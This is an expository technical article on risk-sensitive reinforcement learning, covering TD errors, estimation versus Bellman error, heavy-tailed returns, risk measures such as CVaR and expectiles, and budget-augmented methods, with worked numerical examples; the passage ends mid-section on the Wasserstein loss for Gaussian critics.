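# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the tails of value errors

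## Returns, value estimates and the errors in them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score for it, and adjusts its behaviour to improve its scores over time. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and trading systems.

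Standard reinforcement learning aims for the best average result. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how far a single outcome can stray from the average, and especially how bad rare outcomes can get. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an investor who prefers a bank account with a low guaranteed rate to shares that may earn more or lose heavily. A risk-neutral agent would buy the shares if their average return were higher, while a risk-averse agent might accept the bank's lower return because it is guaranteed.

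### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Work on risk often uses costs instead of rewards. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so the agent tries to keep the total low.

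What matters for a decision is everything that follows from it, and the return adds this up:

G = c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 incurred a hundred steps later counts as about 37.

The return, G, is random. An agent can take the same action in the same state twice and get very different returns, because the environment contains chance and the policy may choose later actions at random. The expected value, Q(s, a), is the average of G over all these possibilities, where s is the state and a is the action.

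The agent does not know Q, so it learns a model, called the critic, to estimate it. In many modern systems, a separate component, the actor, represents the policy. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the actor selects actions, the critic evaluates them, and the critic's errors serve as feedback for improving the actor. The simplest critic outputs one number for each state and action. According to *Value Flows* (2025), most methods still reduce the whole distribution of future returns to that single number.

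### One update, with numbers

A critic could learn by waiting until an episode ends and averaging the returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning starts before the episode ends. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains it with a drive home from work, where the return is the remaining travel time in minutes, without discounting. Twenty minutes into the trip, the driver leaves the highway and expects to need 15 more. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a slow truck on a road too narrow for passing and expects to need another 10.

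The estimate at the highway exit was 15. One step later there is a better figure: 10 minutes already spent plus 10 still expected, or 20. This figure is the target, and the TD error is the gap between target and estimate:

TD error = 10 + 10 − 15 = 5

The critic then moves its estimate part of the way towards the target. With a step size of ½, the estimate for the highway exit rises from 15 to 17.5. In general form, with step size η and with s′ and a′ for the next state and action:

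Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Half of the target in this example is itself a guess. Training a critic on targets that contain its own estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn before the trip is over, but an error in the estimate for a later state spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

The driver got home 23 minutes after leaving the highway, so the actual return was 8 more than the estimate of 15. The TD errors from the exit onwards were 5, 3 and 0, which also add up to 8. As long as the critic stays fixed during the episode, the return minus the estimate always equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onwards.

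### Three gaps that go by the name of value error

People use "value error" loosely for three different things, and the drive home has an example of each.

The spread of the return is how much actual trip times vary around their true average. This trip took 23 minutes from the exit; without the truck it might have taken 13. The TD error is the 5-minute gap between the old estimate and the one-step target. The estimation error is the gap between the critic's estimate of 15 and the true average time from the exit, which cannot be determined from a single trip. According to the textbook chapter, the truck was probably just bad luck. If so, and if the true average is 15, the estimation error was zero before the update, and raising the estimate to 17.5 made the critic less accurate.

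The risk of an action depends directly on the spread of its return distribution, because the return the agent receives is drawn from that distribution. Even a perfect critic would not reduce this spread.

Estimation error affects risk less directly, because it can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose an action always gives a return of −50, but the critic has no data on it and estimates −5. The agent takes the action and receives −50, even though the outcome involves no chance. In some settings even one such mistake is unacceptable, so a careful designer will also want protection against estimation error. More data removes this error but not the spread of returns. The TD error is a training residual, and it affects risk even less directly, only through what the critic and the actor learn from it.

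Unfortunately, the TD error is also the easiest of these to observe. It is available at every step for free, whereas the estimation error is often unmeasurable, since computing it requires the true Q. So there is a standing temptation to treat small TD errors as evidence of an accurate critic. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed how badly this can go. They studied the Bellman error, which is the expected TD error for a given state and action. Apart from its sign, it equals

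(estimation error now) − γ × (expected estimation error at the next step)

When a critic's errors at successive states have the same sign, they mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of size 1. A critic that is off by 1, up or down at random, has a Bellman error of the same average size, although it is a hundred times more accurate.

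Missing data makes the Bellman error an even less reliable measure of estimation error. Suppose there are two states and no costs, so every true value is zero, and the dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. A critic that assigns the first state a value of one million and the second a value of one million divided by γ has zero Bellman error on the data. The problem also appeared in standard benchmarks, where critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error but a higher estimation error than critics trained by an iterative method.

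If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the critic's value estimates are exactly right. Otherwise, the Bellman error constrains the estimation error only loosely. At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average estimation error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

### Three actions with the same mean and standard deviation

Three example actions show what a critic can fail to capture about the spread. Each ends the episode after a single cost, so the return is that cost.

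- Action A has a Gaussian cost with mean 10 and standard deviation 30.
- Action B costs 0 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise.
- Action C costs 10 + 17.32 × T, where T follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

The Student-t is a bell-shaped distribution whose probabilities fall off as a power of the distance from the centre, far more slowly than a Gaussian's. They fall off more slowly still when there are fewer degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom the standard deviation is √3, and multiplying by 17.32 raises it to 30. A and C can both produce negative costs, which are gains.

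All three actions have mean 10 and standard deviation 30. Beyond that they have little in common:

| | A (Gaussian) | B (two outcomes) | C (Student-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Chance of a cost of 55 or more | 6.7% | 10% | 4.0% |
| Chance of a cost of 100 or more | 0.13% | 10% | 0.69% |
| Chance of a cost of 200 or more | about 1 in 8 billion | none | about 1 in 1,200 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 5.1 | infinite |

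A quantile is a value with a stated share of the outcomes at or below it; for the median, that share is half. A distribution's tail holds its rare, extreme values, and for costs the dangerous tail is the high end. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are much more likely than under a Gaussian with the same variance. A heavy-tailed distribution can still make moderately high values less likely. Action C, which is heavy-tailed, is less likely than A to cost 55 or more, but a cost of 200 is nearly seven million times more likely under C than under A.

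Kurtosis is a rough, single-number measure of tail weight. It is the average of the fourth power of each outcome's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a Gaussian. Action B has a kurtosis of 8.11, of which the one-in-ten outcome contributes 8.10. But B is not heavy-tailed under stricter definitions, which depend on how slowly the probability of exceeding a threshold falls as the threshold rises without limit, because B's outcomes never exceed 100.

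The fourth-power average, or fourth moment, is infinite for C. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* that the reliability of a variance computed from samples depends on the fourth moment, so heavy tails make such estimates noisier. A critic will therefore find C's standard deviation of 30 harder to learn than A's.

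Even if it succeeds, a critic that stores only a mean and a variance holds the same two numbers for all three actions and cannot distinguish them. Its estimation error is zero for each action because that error concerns only the mean. If it treats every return as Gaussian, it is still wrong about the chance that C loses 200, by that factor of nearly seven million. This would be harmless for an agent that maximizes only the average return. Shen and colleagues note that the standard theory can replace a random reward with its mean without loss, but not once risk matters.

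### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data one collects, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and is reduced by learning. In reinforcement learning, according to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), aleatoric uncertainty arises from random rewards, random transitions between states and the randomness of the policy. The spread of the return is aleatoric, and the estimation error is epistemic to the extent that it comes from too little data.

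If the cost of action A has a standard deviation of 30 and a critic averages n observed costs, the critic's error has a standard deviation of 30/√n, which is 3 after a hundred tries and 0.3 after ten thousand. The standard deviation of the cost itself remains 30. The error's standard deviation is proportional to the cost's, so a noisier action takes longer to learn.

TD errors mix the two sources. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) write the expected squared TD error as the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, where the epistemic part is the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean. If the critic estimates the value of action B at 14 instead of 10, the expected squared TD error is 900 + 16 = 916, compared with 900 for an exact estimate. The typical size of a TD error rises from 30 to about 30.3, which is too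 small a change to notice in a training log.

Many agents use prioritised replay, which stores past transitions and retrains more often on those with large TD errors. On noisy transitions the errors stay large even when the estimate is right, so the agent keeps retraining on transitions from which it can learn nothing more. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues trained an ensemble of critics, used the disagreement among them to help estimate the epistemic part of the error, and set priorities by weighing that part against the noise. On a suite of 57 Atari games, this method beat the versions that ranked transitions by TD error.

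The second term in 900 + 16 is the squared value error only because B ends the episode. In a longer task, the target includes the critic's own estimate at the next step, so the second term becomes the squared Bellman error, in which value errors can cancel, as Fujimoto and colleagues describe.

When the critic is exact, only the aleatoric part is left, and it adds up neatly over time. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, proved a result that, for the ordinary return, reads:

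variance now = expected squared TD error + γ² × expected variance at the next step

This equation has the same form as the one for Q, with squared TD errors in place of costs. A second critic can therefore learn the variance by ordinary TD learning, which is one way to build a critic that stores both a mean and a variance.

### Why a heavy tail in one gap need not appear in another

TD errors are easy to collect, but those at the step where the agent makes its decision may not reveal a heavy tail in the return. With a fixed critic, the return minus the estimate is a discounted sum of TD errors, so if the critic is exact and the return is heavy-tailed, some TD errors along the trajectory must take extreme values. These can all occur after the decision. Suppose the penalty for action C arrives ten steps after the choice, with no discounting, and no information about its size arrives earlier.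 An exact critic then has a TD error of zero at the moment of choice. The whole difference between the actual and expected penalty appears in the TD error at the last step, when the agent has no decisions left to make.

The estimation error can be just as uninformative about the return's tail. A critic that has the mean of C exactly right has no estimation error, even though C's returns are heavy-tailed. If a critic learns by averaging returns, the heavy tail usually fades from its error. For action B, averaging a hundred tries reduces the excess kurtosis from 5.1 to 0.05. For C, the middle of the average's distribution becomes Gaussian as the number of tries grows, but the far tail keeps its power-law shape with ever less weight, so some of the return's heavy tail carries over into the estimation error.

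Conversely, a critic's errors can be heavy-tailed even when returns have no spread. Suppose every route through a maze has a fixed return and the policy is deterministic, so chance plays no part in the outcome of any action. If the critic is accurate to within 1 almost everywhere but off by thousands in a few corners where it has no data, its errors across the maze are extremely heavy-tailed, and so are many of the TD errors around those corners.

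Pooling can produce a heavy tail from Gaussian parts. If nine in ten transitions have Gaussian TD errors with standard deviation 1, and the rest have Gaussian TD errors with standard deviation 10, the pooled errors have an excess kurtosis of about 22. Kim and colleagues found that the pooled TD errors of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, looked heavier-tailed than a Gaussian late in training. They distinguish this pooled distribution from the distribution for a given state and action. They also treat their model of TD errors as a complement to models of the return, and state that their simulated benchmarks do not establish safety in real systems.

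## Choosing how to measure the risk of an action

A risk measure turns a distribution of costs into a single number, which lets an agent compare actions. The mean is the simplest, and it equals 10 for each of actions A, B and C. The five measures below can all give high costs extra weight, but which of the three actions is most dangerous depends on the measure.

### Five measures of risk

A variance penalty adds a multiple of the variance to the mean:

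E[G] + λ Var(G)

Here E[G] is the mean of the cost return G, and λ sets how strongly the agent dislikes spread. The score depends only on the mean and variance of G, so A, B and C get the same score whatever λ is. The penalty also counts unusually good outcomes as risk. Suppose one action always costs 10, and another costs 10 nine times in ten and otherwise brings a gain of 100. The second action never costs more than the first, but with λ = 0.02 it scores 20.8 against 10, so the agent chooses the first.

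The entropic measure, which comes from exponential utility, is

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

and a larger β makes the agent more cautious. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, give its expansion for small β, which begins E[G] + (β/2) Var(G). To second order, then, it is a variance penalty with λ = β/2. For a Gaussian those two terms are the whole answer. For other distributions the later terms matter: at β = 0.1 action B scores 77, while the first two terms give 55.

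For action C the entropic measure is infinite at every positive β, because the exponential grows faster than the power-law probabilities shrink. The two-term expansion does not show this, since at β = 0.01 it gives 14.5 for both A and C. A sample estimate is also finite, because any sample has a largest cost, but it keeps jumping upwards as more extreme costs are sampled.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost x that the return G exceeds with probability at most α, so that P(G > x) ≤ α. VaR marks where the tail starts but doesn't measure how large the costs beyond that point are. At α = 15%, action B has a VaR of 0 because its cost exceeds 0 only 10% of the time, and its VaR would still be 0 if the bad outcome cost a million instead of 100.

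Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 15% it is 67 for action B, and it rises to about 667,000 when the bad outcome becomes a million. A second way to write CVaR will matter later:

CVaR_α(G) = min over b of { b + E[(G − b)₊] / α }

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (G − b)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold b. The best threshold is the VaR. CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, so it is finite for action C.

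An expectile balances the average overshoot against the average undershoot. The expectile at level ν is the number e that satisfies

ν E[(G − e)₊] = (1 − ν) E[(e − G)₊]

With ν = ½ the expectile is the mean, and values above ½ make the agent risk-averse. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that, applied to costs, makes the expectile the highest average cost an adversary could cause by multiplying the odds of any one event by ν/(1 − ν). At ν = 0.9 that factor is 9, so the adversary can raise the odds of B's bad outcome from 1:9 to 1:1, which gives an expectile of 50. According to *Learning Rates for Kernel-Based Expectile Regression* (2017), quantiles depend on the order of the observations, while expectiles also depend on their size and so respond to extreme values.

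The table applies the five measures to the three actions.

| | A (Gaussian) | B (two outcomes) | C (Student-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.005 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 14.5 | 15.9 | infinite |
| VaR, α = 5% | 59 | 100 | 51 |
| VaR, α = 1% | 80 | 100 | 89 |
| CVaR, α = 50% | 34 | 20 | 29 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 63 | 100 | 60 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 72 | 100 | 77 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 90 | 100 | 131 |
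| Expectile, ν = 0.9 | 36 | 50 | 33 |
| Expectile, ν = 0.99 | 62 | 92 | 73 |

B is the safest action by CVaR at α = 50%, C is the safest at 10%, and A is the safest at 5% and 1%, so the choice of level matters as much as the choice of measure. At 10%, the heavy-tailed action looks slightly safer than the Gaussian one because its moderately high costs are rarer and its extreme costs are too rare to offset this in the average.

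Researchers often want a risk measure to be coherent. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) lists the four properties this requires. First, if one action never costs more than another, its risk is no higher. Second, adding a guaranteed cost of 5 raises the risk by exactly 5. Third, doubling every cost doubles the risk. Fourth, the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. CVaR and risk-averse expectiles have all four properties. The variance penalty fails the first, as the example of the free chance of a gain showed, and the entropic measure fails the third. VaR fails the fourth. At α = 15%, one copy of B has a VaR of 0, but two independent copies together have a VaR of 100, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is 19%, which is greater than α.

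Expectiles also suit learning because they are elicitable, meaning that they minimise some average loss over samples, as the mean minimises the squared error. A critic can therefore learn them directly, one sample at a time. Patel and colleagues cite a proof that expectiles are the only elicitable coherent risk measures.

### Putting risk into the TD error

A critic that stores one number per action can still account for risk if its update treats bad surprises differently from good ones. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed such a rule in 2002, and Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. Written for costs, with δ for the TD error and η for the step size, the rule is

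Q ← Q + η(1 + κ)δ if δ is positive, and Q ← Q + η(1 − κ)δ otherwise

where κ lies between 0 and 1 for a cautious agent. Take κ = 0.8 and action B, with the estimate at 50. A cost of 100 gives a TD error of 50 and pushes the estimate up by 90η. A cost of 0 gives −50 and pulls it down by 10η. The first happens once for every nine times the second does, so the pushes cancel and the estimate stays near 50. That is the 0.9 expectile from the table. In general the rule leads to the expectile at level ν = (1 + κ)/2, a link that Bellini and colleagues draw between asymmetric learning rates and expectiles.

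This simple rule has a drawback in longer tasks. Because of bootstrapping, it gives the same lopsided weight to surprises that come from errors in the critic's estimate for the next state. Errors that fluctuate around zero would average out under ordinary TD learning, but here they push the value up, so the agent treats noise in its critic as risk in the environment.

Shen and colleagues generalised the rule by passing the TD error through any increasing utility function u before the update. The critic then converges to the value m for which the average of u(target − m) equals a chosen reference level. They proved convergence for Q-learning, the standard method in which the target uses the best available next action. The proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that the slope of u stay between two positive constants. The exponential function violates the second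 condition, so they truncate it at large values. For a heavy-tailed cost, that truncation removes the part of the tail that made the entropic measure infinite.

In their main test, 30 volunteers played 80 rounds of an investment game, deciding three times per round how much to invest in a fictitious stock. Bold investment paid best, at 90 per round on average, while consistently cautious investment led to an average loss of 9.75. Seventeen volunteers mostly followed the bold path, six the cautious one, and seven showed no clear preference. Shen and colleagues fitted several learning models to each person's choices and compared them by a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The model with transformed TD errors scored 500 points below standard Q-learning, while a model that transformed only the rewards scored 23 points below standard Q-learning.

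The study also scanned the volunteers' brains. TD errors from the risk-sensitive model correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier work had linked to reward learning, and the model's value estimates correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula. The value estimates of standard Q-learning predicted no activity, even at a lenient statistical threshold. This is decent evidence that people learn from something like a transformed TD error, but it is a poor argument for copying them, because most of the fitted curves were risk-averse for better-than-expected outcomes and risk-seeking for worse-than-expected ones, where a designer worried about disasters would want caution.

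Delétang and colleagues, a group at DeepMind that included Pedro Ortega, wanted a rule that learns the entropic measure itself, which they call the free energy. They replaced the two fixed weights with a smooth one:

Q ← Q + 2ησ(βδ)δ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the target is Gaussian, the rule provably has only one resting point, mean + (β/2) × variance, which is the entropic measure of a Gaussian. In a test with 4,000 samples, the estimates settled on the right values for Gaussian data and on wrong ones for uniform data, although a larger β still gave a larger estimate. The rule can underestimate or overestimate. For action B, it settles at 14.4 instead of 15.9 when β is 0.01, and at 99.9 instead of 77 when β is 0.1. For action C, no finite target exists.

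### Learning the entropic measure with an actor and a critic

Without the Gaussian assumption, a critic can learn the exponential of the entropic value, Z = exp(βQ). For undiscounted costs this obeys a simple recursion:

Z(s, a) = exp(βc) × the average of Z at the next step

Ordinary samples give an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, whereas the logarithm biases sample estimates for Q itself. But Z can be too large for the number format that most neural networks use. With β = 0.1 and a cost return of 1,000, Z is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

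Granados and Pacheco trained such critics on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, with four values of β. Learning Z directly found an optimal policy for only one of them. Their own method makes the network output the logarithm of Z, and normalises and clips the gradients. It found optimal policies for all four. In three simulated robot tasks with a region of noisy rewards, the full actor-critic method learned to avoid the region and earned average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods.

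The noise in that region was Gaussian, so the entropic measure had a finite value to learn. With a heavy-tailed cost, the method would still train because clipping keeps every update finite, but its output would depend on the clipping threshold. Granados and Pacheco warn that the exponential may remain unstable in some settings and that β needs tuning for each task.

### Risk over an episode and risk at every step

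So far each example action ended the episode. When costs arrive over several steps, there are two ways to apply a risk measure ρ. Static risk applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. Dynamic or nested risk applies it afresh at each step, to the cost of that step plus the already risk-adjusted value of what follows:

static: ρ(c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …)
dynamic: ρ(c₁ + γρ(c₂ + γρ(c₃ + …)))

The dynamic risk equals the risk of the total cost when the risk measure is the mean, but the two can differ greatly when it is CVaR. Suppose an agent takes action B ten times in a row without discounting, and α is 10%. Each application of CVaR adds 100, so the dynamic risk is 1,000. That is the cost of an episode in which all ten actions go wrong, which happens once in ten billion episodes. The CVaR of the total cost, which is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is 285.

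Dynamic risk is still popular because it keeps the recursive form that TD learning needs. The transformed TD errors above optimise a risk of this kind. Dynamic risk also keeps the agent's judgements consistent over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this consistency to mean that if two plans give the same reward now and the first is no riskier from the next step on, then the first is no riskier now. Under mild conditions, every measure with this property must have the nested form.

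A designer would like a risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the return and gives judgements that stay consistent. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic family has both properties, including its two limits, the mean and the worst case. If the measure must also be coherent, only those two limits remain. So anyone who wants the CVaR of the episode's return has to give up consistency in this sense.

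### A two-step example

Suppose an agent has no choice at the first step, which costs 0 with probability 90% and 100 with probability 10%. At the second step, it chooses between a safe action that costs 20 and a gamble with the same possible costs and probabilities as the first step. The aim is to minimise the CVaR of the total undiscounted cost at α = 20%.

An agent that picks the action with the lower CVaR at the second step always chooses the safe action, because its CVaR is 20 and the gamble's is 50. The total is then 120 in a tenth of episodes and 20 in the rest, so the worst fifth averages 70.

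A better policy is to play safe after a good start and gamble after a bad one. The total cost is then 200 in 1% of episodes, 100 in 9% and 20 in the other 90%, and the worst fifth averages 65. After a bad start, the episode belongs to the worst fifth whatever the agent does, so only the average remaining cost matters, which is 10 for the gamble and 20 for the safe action. After a good start, a failed gamble would put another episode in the worst fifth. Always gambling gives a worst-fifth average of 100, so a policy that ignores the first cost cannot do better than 70, even if it chooses at random.

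The loss here is 5. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, give an example with a much larger loss. An agent chooses twice between a certain cost of 5 and a gamble that gains 100 nine times in ten and costs 10 otherwise, with α at 10%. At the last choice, the certain cost has the lower CVaR, 5 against 10. Because the agent will take the certain cost then, the certain cost also looks better at the first choice, and the total cost is 10. If the agent had gambled both times, even the worst tenth of episodes would have averaged a gain of 79.

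A better critic does not solve this problem, because every return distribution in both examples is already exactly right. The problem comes from the rule for choosing among them. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for measures of this kind other than the mean, applying the rule repeatedly is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, or even to converge.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the total cost so far in the episode. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to do this for CVaR, using the formula with the threshold b. For a fixed b, minimising CVaR amounts to minimising the average overshoot (G − b)₊, which is an ordinary expected value. The agent starts with a budget of b, subtracts each cost from it, and includes the remainder in the state. An outer search finds the best starting budget.

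In the two-step example, the best starting budget is 20. After a good start, all 20 remain, so the safe action uses up the budget without overshooting it, while the gamble overshoots by 8 on average. After a bad start, the budget is −80 and every further cost adds to the overshoot. The gamble is then better because it adds 10 on average, while the safe action adds 20. The ordinary state is the same in both cases, so the agent has to use the budget to choose the right action. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes this extra variable as the information that keeps later decisions in line with the initial objective.

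The same method works for other static measures. In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved that the state and the reward accumulated so far are enough for an optimal policy under any objective that is a weighted average of quantiles, including VaR and CVaR. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses this method for a family of static measures in fixed-length problems. Another approach adjusts the risk level at each step instead of tracking costs, but it can fail to find the optimal policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces these failures to consistency conditions on how the approach assigns risk levels to later states.

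*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove two practical weaknesses of Bäuerle and Ott's method. First, the method penalizes the agent only for the final overshoot, so a disaster at the first step produces no signal until the end. Second, with no penalty at intermediate steps, the update equation just sets each value to γ times the average of the next ones. The zero function is the only bounded solution to this equation, so an agent that starts with a table of zeros, as most do, never learns anything.

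Muni and colleagues subtract from the value the overshoot that has already occurred. With z for the remaining budget, the agent then pays at each step

(c − z)₊ − (−z)₊

which is the increase in overshoot that this step causes. It is zero while the budget lasts and equals the full cost once the budget is gone. In the example, a first cost of 100 against a budget of 20 now produces a charge of 80 immediately. The next budget is (z − c)/γ, and the new update equation is

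W(s, z) = min over a of { (c − z)₊ − (−z)₊ + γ × the average of W(s′, (z − c)/γ) }

They proved that repeated updates converge to the correct solution from any bounded starting point.

The budget is a continuous number, so the algorithms round it to a grid. This introduces an error in the CVaR of at most γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing. At γ = 0.99 and α = 1%, the bound is 9,900 times the spacing, which is a very loose guarantee. In a test problem, the error vanished as the grid became finer. A simulation used 5,000 budget levels for a robot crossing a map, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. As α fell from 100% to 1%, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer craters, and at small α it had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral agent. One training run yields the policies for every α, because α only changes the starting budget.

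The method has so far been limited to problems small enough for a table. Its theory also assumes that costs are bounded and that the state and action fully determine them. Action C violates both assumptions.

### Risk per period in a process without an end

A factory or an energy store runs indefinitely, and its operator may care more about expensive days than about a discounted total. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system reaches its steady state. Their algorithm learns from one continuous run. It raises its VaR estimate by a step of size 1 − α when a cost exceeds the estimate and lowers it by α otherwise. It uses this estimate to learn action values, while the policy shifts slowly towards the actions that currently look best. In experiments on machine replacement and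 energy storage, it came closer to the optimal CVaR on average than an earlier method.

The theory covers any continuous cost distribution with a finite variance, including a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, so it applies to costs like those of action C. However, the convergence guarantee for the policy is local, so it holds only once the policy is close enough to a good one. The criterion also does not account for clustering, as Wang and colleagues point out. A plant with one bad day in ten scores the same whether those days are scattered at random or come in runs of a month, even if only the runs would bankrupt it.

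### Which measure and which level

The choice of measure matters when the return distribution is heavy-tailed or its shape is unknown. For Gaussian returns, the choice would make little difference, because each of the five measures depends only on the mean and the standard deviation.

A variance penalty takes the least computation, because a second TD critic can estimate the variance. It suits problems where the returns are close to Gaussian or where variation in either direction is harmful. The entropic measure has the strongest theory for long tasks, since its static and dynamic versions coincide for undiscounted costs, but it requires tails that fall off at least exponentially. It is the wrong choice if the costs might follow a power law, because its true value can be infinite even when the estimate from data is finite.

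VaR suits a hard limit, such as a tank that can overflow in no more than 1% of episodes, when the size of the overflow doesn't matter. It remains finite even when the mean is infinite. If the size of the overflow does matter, training on VaR can make the worst 1% of outcomes arbitrarily bad in exchange for a small improvement at the threshold.

Expectiles are the easiest to learn and respond to the size of extreme costs. Their level has no plain meaning like "the worst 5%", so it is hard to agree on one with an engineer or a regulator. Patel and colleagues trained policies on a 0.9 expectile in three simulated robot tasks and reported lower 0.9 expectiles of cost than with three alternatives, one of them based on CVaR. On the hardest task, a hopping robot, the average return was 1,055 (standard deviation 656), compared with 340 (standard deviation 130) for a basic risk-neutral method. A risk-neutral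 method should have the higher average return, so the result probably reflects easier training more than the merits of expectiles as a risk measure. Patel and colleagues suspect that the lopsided weighting helped but have no theory to explain it.

CVaR of the episode return is the best default for tail risk. It is coherent, it is finite whenever the mean return is finite, and it measures something people want to know, which is how bad the bad cases are on average. Using it requires a budget variable in the state and data from rare episodes.

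That need determines how small α can be. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 fall in the worst tenth and only 10 in the worst hundredth, and for a cost like C, one of those 10 can dominate the average. Bastani and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall during learning grows in proportion to 1/α and the square root of the number of episodes. Dividing α by 10 therefore takes 100 times as many episodes to keep the same guarantee per episode.

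A level of 10% to 50% is therefore easy to learn, and it is reasonable when bad outcomes are common and the agent can absorb them. But it is a poor guide to the risk of disaster. At 10%, for example, C looked safer than A. A level of 1% distinguishes A from C, but the estimate rests on so few episodes that it usually needs either far more data or an assumption about the shape of the tail. At levels below the frequency of the rarest cost in the data, the estimate depends entirely on that assumption. Since no single level captures everything, it makes sense to train at a level that the data can support and compare the resulting policies at several smaller ones.

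## What a Gaussian critic gets wrong about the tail

CVaR at a small α is hard to learn from samples because few episodes reach the tail. A Gaussian critic avoids this problem by assuming that the return is normally distributed, which fixes the shape of the tail. It outputs a mean and a variance for each state and action and computes CVaR from them with a formula.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) used this design for simulated driving. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, adapted it to tasks where the safety cost is separate from the reward.

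### Learning the variance

The critic learns the mean with the usual TD update. For the variance, write the return as G = c + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step onwards. Squaring this, averaging, and subtracting the squared mean gives

V(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q′] + γ² E[V′] + γ² E[Q′²] − Q(s, a)²

Here V is the variance of the return, Q′ and V′ are the mean and variance at the next state and action, and E averages over the possible next states and actions. Both papers use this form, which assumes that the state and action determine the immediate cost c. Since Q = c + γE[Q′], most of the terms cancel:

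V(s, a) = γ² × (E[V′] + Var(Q′))

The variance therefore comes from both the spread that will remain after the next step and the differences between the means of the possible next states. For a fixed cost, this is the same equation Sherstan and colleagues wrote with squared TD errors.

Suppose an action costs 2 and then leads to a calm state with probability 0.9 or a busy state with probability 0.1, and there is no discounting. The calm state has no further cost, and the busy state's further cost is Gaussian with mean 80 and standard deviation 20. The mean return is 2 + 0.1 × 80 = 10. The average variance within the states is 0.1 × 20² = 40 and the variance between their means is 0.9 × 0.1 × 80² = 576, so the return has variance 616 and standard deviation 24.8.

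The critic's mean and standard deviation are exactly right, but the return is not Gaussian. It is 2 nine times in ten and about 82 otherwise, so the worst tenth of outcomes averages 82. For a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, that average would be 54. The critic had the right distribution for both next states, but a single update lost the shape of the return by fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, which is generally not Gaussian.

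### The Wasserstein loss

To train the critic, both algorithms measure how far its current Gaussian is from the target Gaussian. They use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. Each quantile of a Gaussian is its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so the average squared gap between quantiles is simple:

W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

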